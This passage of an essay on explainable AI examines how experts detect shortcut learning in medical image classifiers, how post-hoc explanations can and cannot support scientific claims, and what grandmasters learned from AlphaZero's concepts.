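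Medical knowledge can also prevent shortcuts when people assemble the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a search for shortcuts in four collections of COVID-19 X-rays. Differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in the collection assembled by computer scientists, but the three curated by medical professionals had no such differences.

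### Dermatologists and redrawn skin lesions

A heat map can show that a classifier relies on a mole, but not whether it responds to the mole's colour, texture or shape. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) addressed this limitation in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*. They trained generative models to redraw each picture of a skin lesion in two versions, one that a given classifier labelled benign and one it labelled malignant. Two dermatologists compared the versions without knowing how the classifier had labelled them. They judged which looked more like melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and described the differences in their own words. Together they examined thousands of images for five classifiers, two of them from smartphone apps.

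Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier. It usually pushed the prediction towards melanoma, which matches dermatologists' own practice. The exception was ModelDerm on images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument, and its training data had contained no such images. Some classifiers also responded to irregular pigment networks or a bluish-white veil, both recognised signs of melanoma. But the dermatologists also listed hair, texture and pinkness of the surrounding skin, and the team found no literature showing that dermatologists commonly use these as signs.

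Most of these attributes are hard to edit without changing others, but colour is easy, so the researchers shifted the colours of 20,260 images and ran the classifiers again. With pinker images, DeepDerm predicted benign lesions more often and Scanoma predicted malignant ones more often, as expected from the dermatologists' notes. This confirms the effect of colour directly, but the evidence for the other attributes still depends on how well the generative models isolated the features that affect predictions. For example, the surrounding skin was darker in many malignant versions, and the researchers could not tell whether the classifiers were responding to skin tone or to lighting.

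Experts can also be too quick to explain a shortcut. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), the dermatologist Roxana Daneshjou, a co-author of the audit, suggested that a training set may have contained many melanomas on hairy skin. This would fit the ordinary photographs, in which hair made a lesion seem malignant, but in dermatoscope images hair usually made it seem benign. Developers could check her suggestion by counting how often hair appears with each diagnosis in the training data.

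### Adding one disease to an X-ray

Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *RoentMod*, suspected that models trained to detect many diseases partly recognise sick patients in general and then raise their predictions for every disease. To audit models for this shortcut, they built a tool that adds one disease to a real chest X-ray and keeps the patient's other anatomy largely the same.

Two radiologists first checked the tool by each judging 400 edited X-rays without knowing which disease the researchers had requested. About 93% of the images looked realistic. For six of the eight diseases tested, the requested disease was visible in 89% to 99% of cases. The tool was less reliable for emphysema and lung nodules, so the researchers dropped both.

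They then added one disease at a time to X-rays that had shown no disease and ran four existing models on them. All four models also changed their predictions for diseases they had not added. Ark+ used such shortcuts the least of the four, but adding a lung mass still raised its predictions for every other disease by 20 to 58 percentile points.

The radiologists found an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the images for most other diseases, although nobody had requested it. A model that reported an enlarged heart in those images may therefore have been correct. But this side effect does little to explain why a model would predict a hernia after the tool added fluid to the lungs.

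Cooke and colleagues also trained a new model on real and edited X-rays together. It relied much less on unrelated diseases than a comparable model trained only on real X-rays. On new images from the same hospital, the AUC for fluid in the lungs rose from 0.77 to 0.90. On a Spanish dataset, the AUC rose by 1 to 11 points for five of the six diseases and fell slightly for lung masses. But the new model tended to underestimate one disease when another was present, because the edited training images had only one added disease each.

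### A patient's sex in retinal photographs

In the cases so far, medical knowledge pointed towards real problems, but it can also make people too sceptical. Ophthalmologists find it hard to tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, but in 2018 Poplin and colleagues reported a neural network that predicted it with an AUC of 0.97. An expert could reasonably have suspected that the network was using a shortcut. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) wrote in their letter *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that the result had captivated many ophthalmologists but nobody had yet replicated it.

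Others soon confirmed that such predictions are possible. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict sex. According to *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, they used 175,825 photographs, and the model was 86.5% accurate on similar photographs and 78.6% accurate on photographs from elsewhere. In *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021) reached an AUC of 0.80 with photographs from a varied group of patients and 0.90 with three-dimensional scans.

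Explanations have not revealed what the models detect. Korot's model seemed to rely on the fovea, the spot responsible for sharp vision, and Munk's on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, published in 2026, still describes the features behind the predictions as elusive. Another team designed measurements by hand and found a few that help distinguish the sexes, but DeGrave points out in a thesis that it is unclear whether the neural networks use the same ones.

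An expert who dismissed the first model because no doctor could do the task would have been wrong about what retinal photographs contain. But the tests on outside data do not prove that the cue is anatomical, since photographs from several hospitals could contain the same shortcut.

### When an explanation and an expert disagree

When an expert objects to an explanation, the explanation, the model or the expert may be wrong. The asthma case adds a fourth possibility, that all three are right about the past but the model is still unsuitable for the planned decision. Each possibility needs a different test.

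| What may be wrong | Test | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation | Change what it highlights and run the model again, with random changes for comparison | The output changes no more than after random changes |
| The model | Run it on cases in which the suspicious cue and the right answer no longer go together | Accuracy falls sharply |
| The expert | Remove every known shortcut, and compare the expert's view with confirmed outcomes | The model still works, or the outcomes contradict the expert |
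| The planned use | Find out how the recorded outcomes arose and which decisions the model will change | The outcomes depended on care that the new decisions would withdraw |

Testing the explanation first makes sense because it usually takes only a few runs of the model. But an unchanged output does not always mean that the model ignores the highlighted cue. Suppose a classifier labels a picture "horse" whenever it detects a tag or a saddle. If a picture contains both, removing the tag alone will not change the label. One has to remove both, or remove the tag from pictures without saddles.

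Researchers can also test the explanation method on a model known not to use the cue. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes a skin-cancer classifier trained on images without a certain artefact. The researchers then inserted the artefact into other images, raising its correlation with melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. Because the classifier cannot have learned to use an artefact absent from its training images, a method that rates the artefact as important is describing the new images instead of the model.

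If the model uses the cue, the next step is to find or create cases that separate the cue from the disease. *DDxBasis* (2026) reports such a test with a coloured dot added to skin images. When the researchers moved the dot to images of other diagnoses, models trained with the dot lost 25.1 and 11.5 percentage points of performance, while a model trained without it was unaffected.

The cue may also be a patient's age or sex, which researchers cannot move from one image to another and which may have a legitimate connection with the disease. For example, a model may link signs of ageing with glaucoma because both involve the same changes in the eye, or because the glaucoma patients in its data were older. *Shortcut or Overlap* (2026) separates these explanations by comparing patients matched on demographic characteristics. If the researchers had matched patients on age alone, they would have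 mistaken four shortcuts based on sex for biological links.

An expert's judgement has to be tested against an independent standard, such as a biopsy or the patient's later course, because a second expert with the same training may make the same mistake. It also helps if experts record their judgements before they learn what the model predicted, as the dermatologists did. None of these tests is enough to show that a model is suitable for its planned use. Data from a new hospital that also sends asthma patients to intensive care would confirm the misleading pattern, so somebody who knows how hospitals treat these patients has to ask whether the treatment explains it.

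### Why agreement needs testing too

When an explanation shows what people expected, they have less reason to investigate it, and confirmation bias makes it easier to accept. But a model and an expert can agree and both be wrong. In the dermatology audit, Scanoma classified a benign lesion as malignant partly because of its dark, irregular pigment. The dermatologists on the team would have ordered a biopsy for the same reason. Across the redrawn images, Scanoma agreed with the dermatologists more than any other classifier did, although some others predicted the diagnosis better.

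*Mask of Truth* tested models on medical images with different regions covered. Some models could still make predictions from regions irrelevant to the diagnosis, which is strong evidence of a shortcut. For glaucoma, covering regions revealed no shortcut, but the study warns that a model could still use the wrong feature within the correct part of the eye. To detect this, someone would have to alter individual features inside that part, such as its colour or contrast.

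Learned features that look familiar need the same caution. In *Shortcut or Overlap*, an ophthalmologist judged 13 of 19 learned features from one retinal model to be clinically meaningful. But 7 of the model's 20 best features for predicting glaucoma were also among its 20 best for predicting an age of 60 or over. A clinician may recognise a sign of disease in such a feature without noticing that it also predicts age.

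A reader can also miss a shortcut by seeing too few explanations. According to DeGrave's thesis, developers of earlier COVID-19 models had published only one to three heat maps each. If a shortcut appears in a fifth of the pictures, as the tag did among the horses, the chance that three randomly chosen heat maps all miss it is $0.8^3$, or about 51%. Reducing that chance below 5% takes 14 heat maps, or 59 if the shortcut appears in only one picture in 20. These figures hold only if the reader recognises the shortcut on sight, which the researchers did not do with the blue padding.

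### Failures that nobody reports

Published cases cannot show how often experts catch a model's faults. If 100 models have a serious fault, experts notice it in 10, and all 10 cases appear in journals, readers will see ten successes and no failures. We know of a few missed faults only because someone returned to the problem with a better tool, as with chest pain in the pneumonia data. False alarms probably go unreported too, since a hospital that rejects a good model because its explanation looks odd has little reason to publish the case.

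It is also hard to say how much the explanations contributed in the successful cases. The COVID-19 networks failed on outside data before anyone drew a heat map, and someone looking carefully through the horse pictures might have found the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues were introducing a new method, so they had good reason to choose examples where it worked well. Researchers can measure how often experts find faults only if they know in advance where the faults are, as Kaur and colleagues did when they planted errors in income data.

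## Whether explanations of a model teach us about the world

In the case reports, experts mostly used what they already knew to find faults in a model. But scientists who train a model on their data often hope it has learned something they do not know. A geneticist might train a network to predict a disease, see from an attribution that it relies on a certain gene, and conclude that the gene contributes to the disease. This is the third inference described at the start, from the model to the world.

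### What reliability and faithfulness leave out

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this inference fails even with a perfect model and a perfect explanation. Researchers check whether a model is reliable by comparing its predictions with outcomes in nature, and whether an explanation is faithful by examining the model. Neither check tests the mechanism that produces the outcomes in nature. Different mechanisms can produce the same outcomes, so two models can pass both checks equally well even when only one works as nature does, and no combination of the checks can tell them apart.

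Oh and Jin suggest a patient's position in a chest X-ray as a possible example. Suppose every hospital X-rays patients with a certain lung disease lying down and everyone else standing. One model predicts the disease from the lungs and another from the position.

| Patient | Risk predicted from the lungs | Risk predicted from the position |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased lungs, lying down | 0.9 | 0.9 |
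| Healthy lungs, standing | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Diseased lungs, standing | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Healthy lungs, lying down | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Hospital records contain only the first two kinds of patient, so the models are equally accurate. A faithful explanation of the second model would show that it relies on position. Data from more hospitals would not help, because they all follow the same practice. Researchers need a patient from one of the lower rows. They could edit an X-ray to add the disease without changing the position, or find a ward that X-rays everybody in the same position. Either way, they need knowledge of the disease or the hospitals that neither the model nor its explanation contains.

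Any radiologist would reject lying down as a sign of lung disease. Expertise helps less when the misleading feature is plausible. Suppose two genes are always active together, but only one contributes to a disease. A model that uses the other gene predicts just as well, a faithful attribution assigns all the importance to that gene, and a geneticist may see no reason to object. An experiment that switches off one gene at a time could show which one contributes to the disease.

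A faithful explanation of a model can fail to describe the world even if the model uses no misleading feature and is right in every possible case. Suppose a tank receives 1 litre of water in the first minute, 2 in the second, 3 in the third and so on. One model finds the total after $n$ minutes by adding the amounts one minute at a time, which is how the tank fills. Another computes $n(n+1)/2$. They agree for every $n$, but a faithful explanation of the second model describes a multiplication and a halving that correspond to nothing in the tank. A scientist who had the first model and concluded that its steps match the tank's would be correct only by luck, because the same evidence would have led to a false conclusion about the second model.

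One reply is to build known causes into the model, so that it can work only in the right way. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation of such a model may describe nature, but they point out that the scientists supplied this knowledge when they designed the model. The design also fixes only the main steps, and the model may still work quite differently from nature within each one.

The argument is not an objection to using the models for prediction. A hospital that only wants to know who has the disease can use either model as long as the practice of X-raying patients does not change. The argument also applies to interpretable models, since everyone could read the asthma rule and it was still wrong about the disease.

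Oh and Jin show that an explanation's reliability and faithfulness do not prove a claim about nature. These properties can still make the claim more likely. Suppose 10 of 1,000 genes affect a disease, and a model relies on 50 genes that include 8 of those 10. A gene from the model's list has a 16% chance of affecting the disease, compared with 1% for a gene picked at random. Most genes on the list are irrelevant, but a laboratory that can test only 50 genes would do much better to test these than 50 picked at random.

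### Explanations as a source of hypotheses

Two years earlier, Oh (2024) defended this use of explanations in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*. Oh argues that scientists often learn from simplified models they know are wrong in some details, so an explanation that only approximates a neural network can also be useful if researchers state its limits and test what it suggests. In Oh's account, researchers draw a hypothesis from the explanation, test it on the phenomenon itself, and use the results to decide what to examine in the model next.

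Oh also answers Rudin's criticism of post-hoc explanations by noting that an interpretable model is itself only an approximation of nature. But a post-hoc explanation adds a second approximation, so if a hypothesis fails, researchers have to find out whether the error came from the network or from the explanation of it.

The two papers mostly agree. Both accept explanations as a source of hypotheses but require evidence from outside the model before treating a hypothesis as true. The earlier paper calls post-hoc methods legitimate tools for producing scientific knowledge, but only as part of a process that includes testing. The later paper considers explanations without that testing and finds that they cannot support a claim about mechanism. Together, the papers imply that a scientist who has only an attribution may write that a gene could matter, but not that it does.

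Oh and Jin add that even a candidate hypothesis needs some outside support, because an explanation does not distinguish real causes from accidents of the training data. The support can come from existing theory or from similar findings in better-understood systems, or it can be enough that the hypothesis is testable. Most hypotheses can easily meet that last condition, so the requirement rules out few of them. Neither paper specifies how much testing is enough.

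### Fat cells and diabetes

Oh's main example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues (2024). They stained sections of human pancreas to show six kinds of structure, including insulin-producing cells, two other kinds of hormone-producing cell, fat cells and nerves. They trained neural networks to detect diabetes from images of the sections and used attention and attribution methods to highlight the regions that were important to the predictions. They developed several hypotheses from these maps, including that fat cells lie closer to the islets, the clusters of hormone-producing cells, in people with diabetes.

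To test this, the team measured the distance from fat cells to islets in micrometres and compared people with and without diabetes, adjusting for age, sex, body mass index, donor group and staining method. The islets of people with diabetes were significantly closer to fat cells. This is better evidence than the maps, because the distance in the tissue does not depend on what the network computes. However, if the team measured the same sections it had used to train the network, the pattern would still need confirmation in new donors.

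The network found differences between the images, and the attribution methods showed where in the images to look. The scientists chose the stains, which limited what the network could detect. They also identified the highlighted structures, turned a visual impression into a distance they could measure, and decided which other differences between donors could produce the same result. Finally, they proposed a mechanism in which substances released by fat cells affect nearby islets.

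The statistical comparison supports the hypothesis about distance but does not test the mechanism. Diabetes might instead change the tissue, or something else might cause both the disease and the fat. A laboratory could test the mechanism by growing islets with and without fat cells nearby and measuring their insulin release. If the fat cells made no difference, the proposed mechanism would be in doubt, although the network's predictions, the maps and the measured distances would still be correct.

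The best network focused on nerves and other hormone-producing cells rather than on the insulin-producing cells, and Oh writes that this challenges diabetes research's usual focus on them. But a network relies on whatever is easiest to recognise in an image. Damage to the insulin-producing cells could be the main cause of the disease even if it is harder to see.

### Findings that nobody expected

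The islet study depended on people who knew what a pancreas normally looks like. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) call a model interpretable if people can understand its structure, and explainable if people can connect that structure to existing knowledge of the field, so by their definition nobody can explain a model without such knowledge. The same applies to formulas that scientists wrote by hand. Astronomers use simple formulas for how the density of dark matter varies within the clumps it forms, and they know what each parameter does, but they cannot explain why the density varies in that way.

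This definition might seem to rule out discoveries, since existing knowledge does not contain what is new. Gambhir and colleagues consider an example in which a program that searches for formulas analyses data on gravity and returns

$$V(r) = -\frac{GMm}{r} + \frac{\alpha}{r^3}.$$

The first term is Newton's formula for the gravitational energy of two masses at distance $r$, and the second is unexpected. A physicist who knew only Newton's theory could conclude that the program penalized complicated formulas too little, that the model was untrustworthy, or that Newton's theory was incomplete.

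A similar case arose in 1859, when the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein's general relativity, which adds a term proportional to $1/r^3$, explained the difference in 1915. Astronomers needed Newton's prediction to notice the discrepancy, but his theory could not explain it. The formula could not have explained it either, because a slightly flattened Sun would add a term of the same form. Astronomers can tell the two explanations apart by comparing the orbits of several planets, because the effect of a flattened Sun weakens faster with distance than that of relativity.

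The claim therefore holds if "connecting" a model to existing knowledge includes finding a conflict. But Gambhir and colleagues go too far in writing that a genuine discovery must be highly explainable. Le Verrier's result was a discovery even though nobody could explain it for 56 years. The networks that recognise a patient's sex in a retinal photograph also revealed something ophthalmologists did not know, and nobody has yet explained what the networks detect.

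People are also tempted to decide how to interpret a surprising result only after seeing it. Gambhir and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand which results would count as a fault in the model, a programming error or a discovery. A team can't list every surprise in advance, but it can decide which checks a surprising result would have to pass, such as being repeated on data from another instrument.

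They also ask whether explaining machine-learning models has taught physicists anything new. For particle physics their answer is "not yet", although machine learning has made many measurements more precise. In cosmology, however, they say that studies designed to be explainable have produced new insights, for instance into how clumps of dark matter get their structure.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

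Chess allows a more direct test of whether experts can learn something new from a model. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that plays far better than any human, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) showed that many human chess concepts can still be read from its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people do not have.

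They started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strength preferred different moves, since these were likely to involve ideas the program had learned late in training. For each position, they compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero chose with sequences it rejected. They searched for a direction in the network's activations, with as few non-zero entries as possible, along which the chosen sequence scored at least as high as the rejected ones at every move. Each such direction was a candidate concept.

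Most candidates failed one of two tests. In the first, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions illustrating a candidate concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. For the concepts they kept, training on these positions helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. In the second test, they kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction better from AlphaZero's activations on its own games than from its activations on human games. This removed 27.1% of the remainder, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

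Four grandmasters then tried to solve 12 or 16 puzzles each, four for each concept. After that, they studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles and solved new ones based on the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two rounds at random and never named or described the concepts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, thanks Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave for taking part, but the results are anonymous.

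| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

(The 2025 version prints 7 of 15 for the last player, but the percentages in both versions fit 7 of 16.)

All four improved. Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because eight gains and two losses with this average imply at least 0.32 if the concepts are treated as independent. The improvement is still unlikely to be due to chance alone, but it is much less certain than the paper suggests.

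It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned, because studying AlphaZero's moves may have prompted them to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think such experienced players are less susceptible to it, and they call the study a proof of concept. A second group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions would have helped settle the question, as the random positions did for the program.

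One concept shows what a player might have learned. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king so much that White could later give up the queen and still have the better position. Without it, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster called the idea "clever" after seeing the continuation, and solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying AlphaZero's moves and two of four afterwards.

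The 2023 version also describes a grandmaster who found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about gaining space by giving up a pawn, but rejected the right move in a later puzzle on the same concept because the opponent seemed able to keep the extra material. Schut and colleagues suspect that players' established principles sometimes kept them from choosing AlphaZero's move, since several mentioned it in their notes and then chose another.

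The method found the directions and selected the positions, but the grandmasters had to work out for themselves what the positions had in common. Their expertise probably made this possible, although the study included no weaker players for comparison. Even the researchers could describe the concepts only roughly, and they warn that their descriptions may be incomplete.

A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move, so strictly speaking, the grandmasters became better at predicting the model. This is good evidence that they also learned something about chess, because AlphaZero's results show how strong its moves are, and anyone who doubts a move can play it out under known rules. The gap Oh and Jin describe between the model and the world is therefore unusually easy to close in chess.

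*Media Monitor*, summarising an excerpt from a book by the journalist Grace Huckins, notes that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles as a test, and that scientists would probably be dissatisfied with methods they could not fully explain to their peers. Mario Krenn, a University of Tübingen researcher who works on AI for physics, expects computers to produce solutions in physics that physicists cannot understand, perhaps soon, and considers this unacceptable. He hopes that new tools, possibly also based on AI, will break such solutions into manageable parts. Physicists would still have to test those parts against nature, because a part that is easy to understand can still be wrong.
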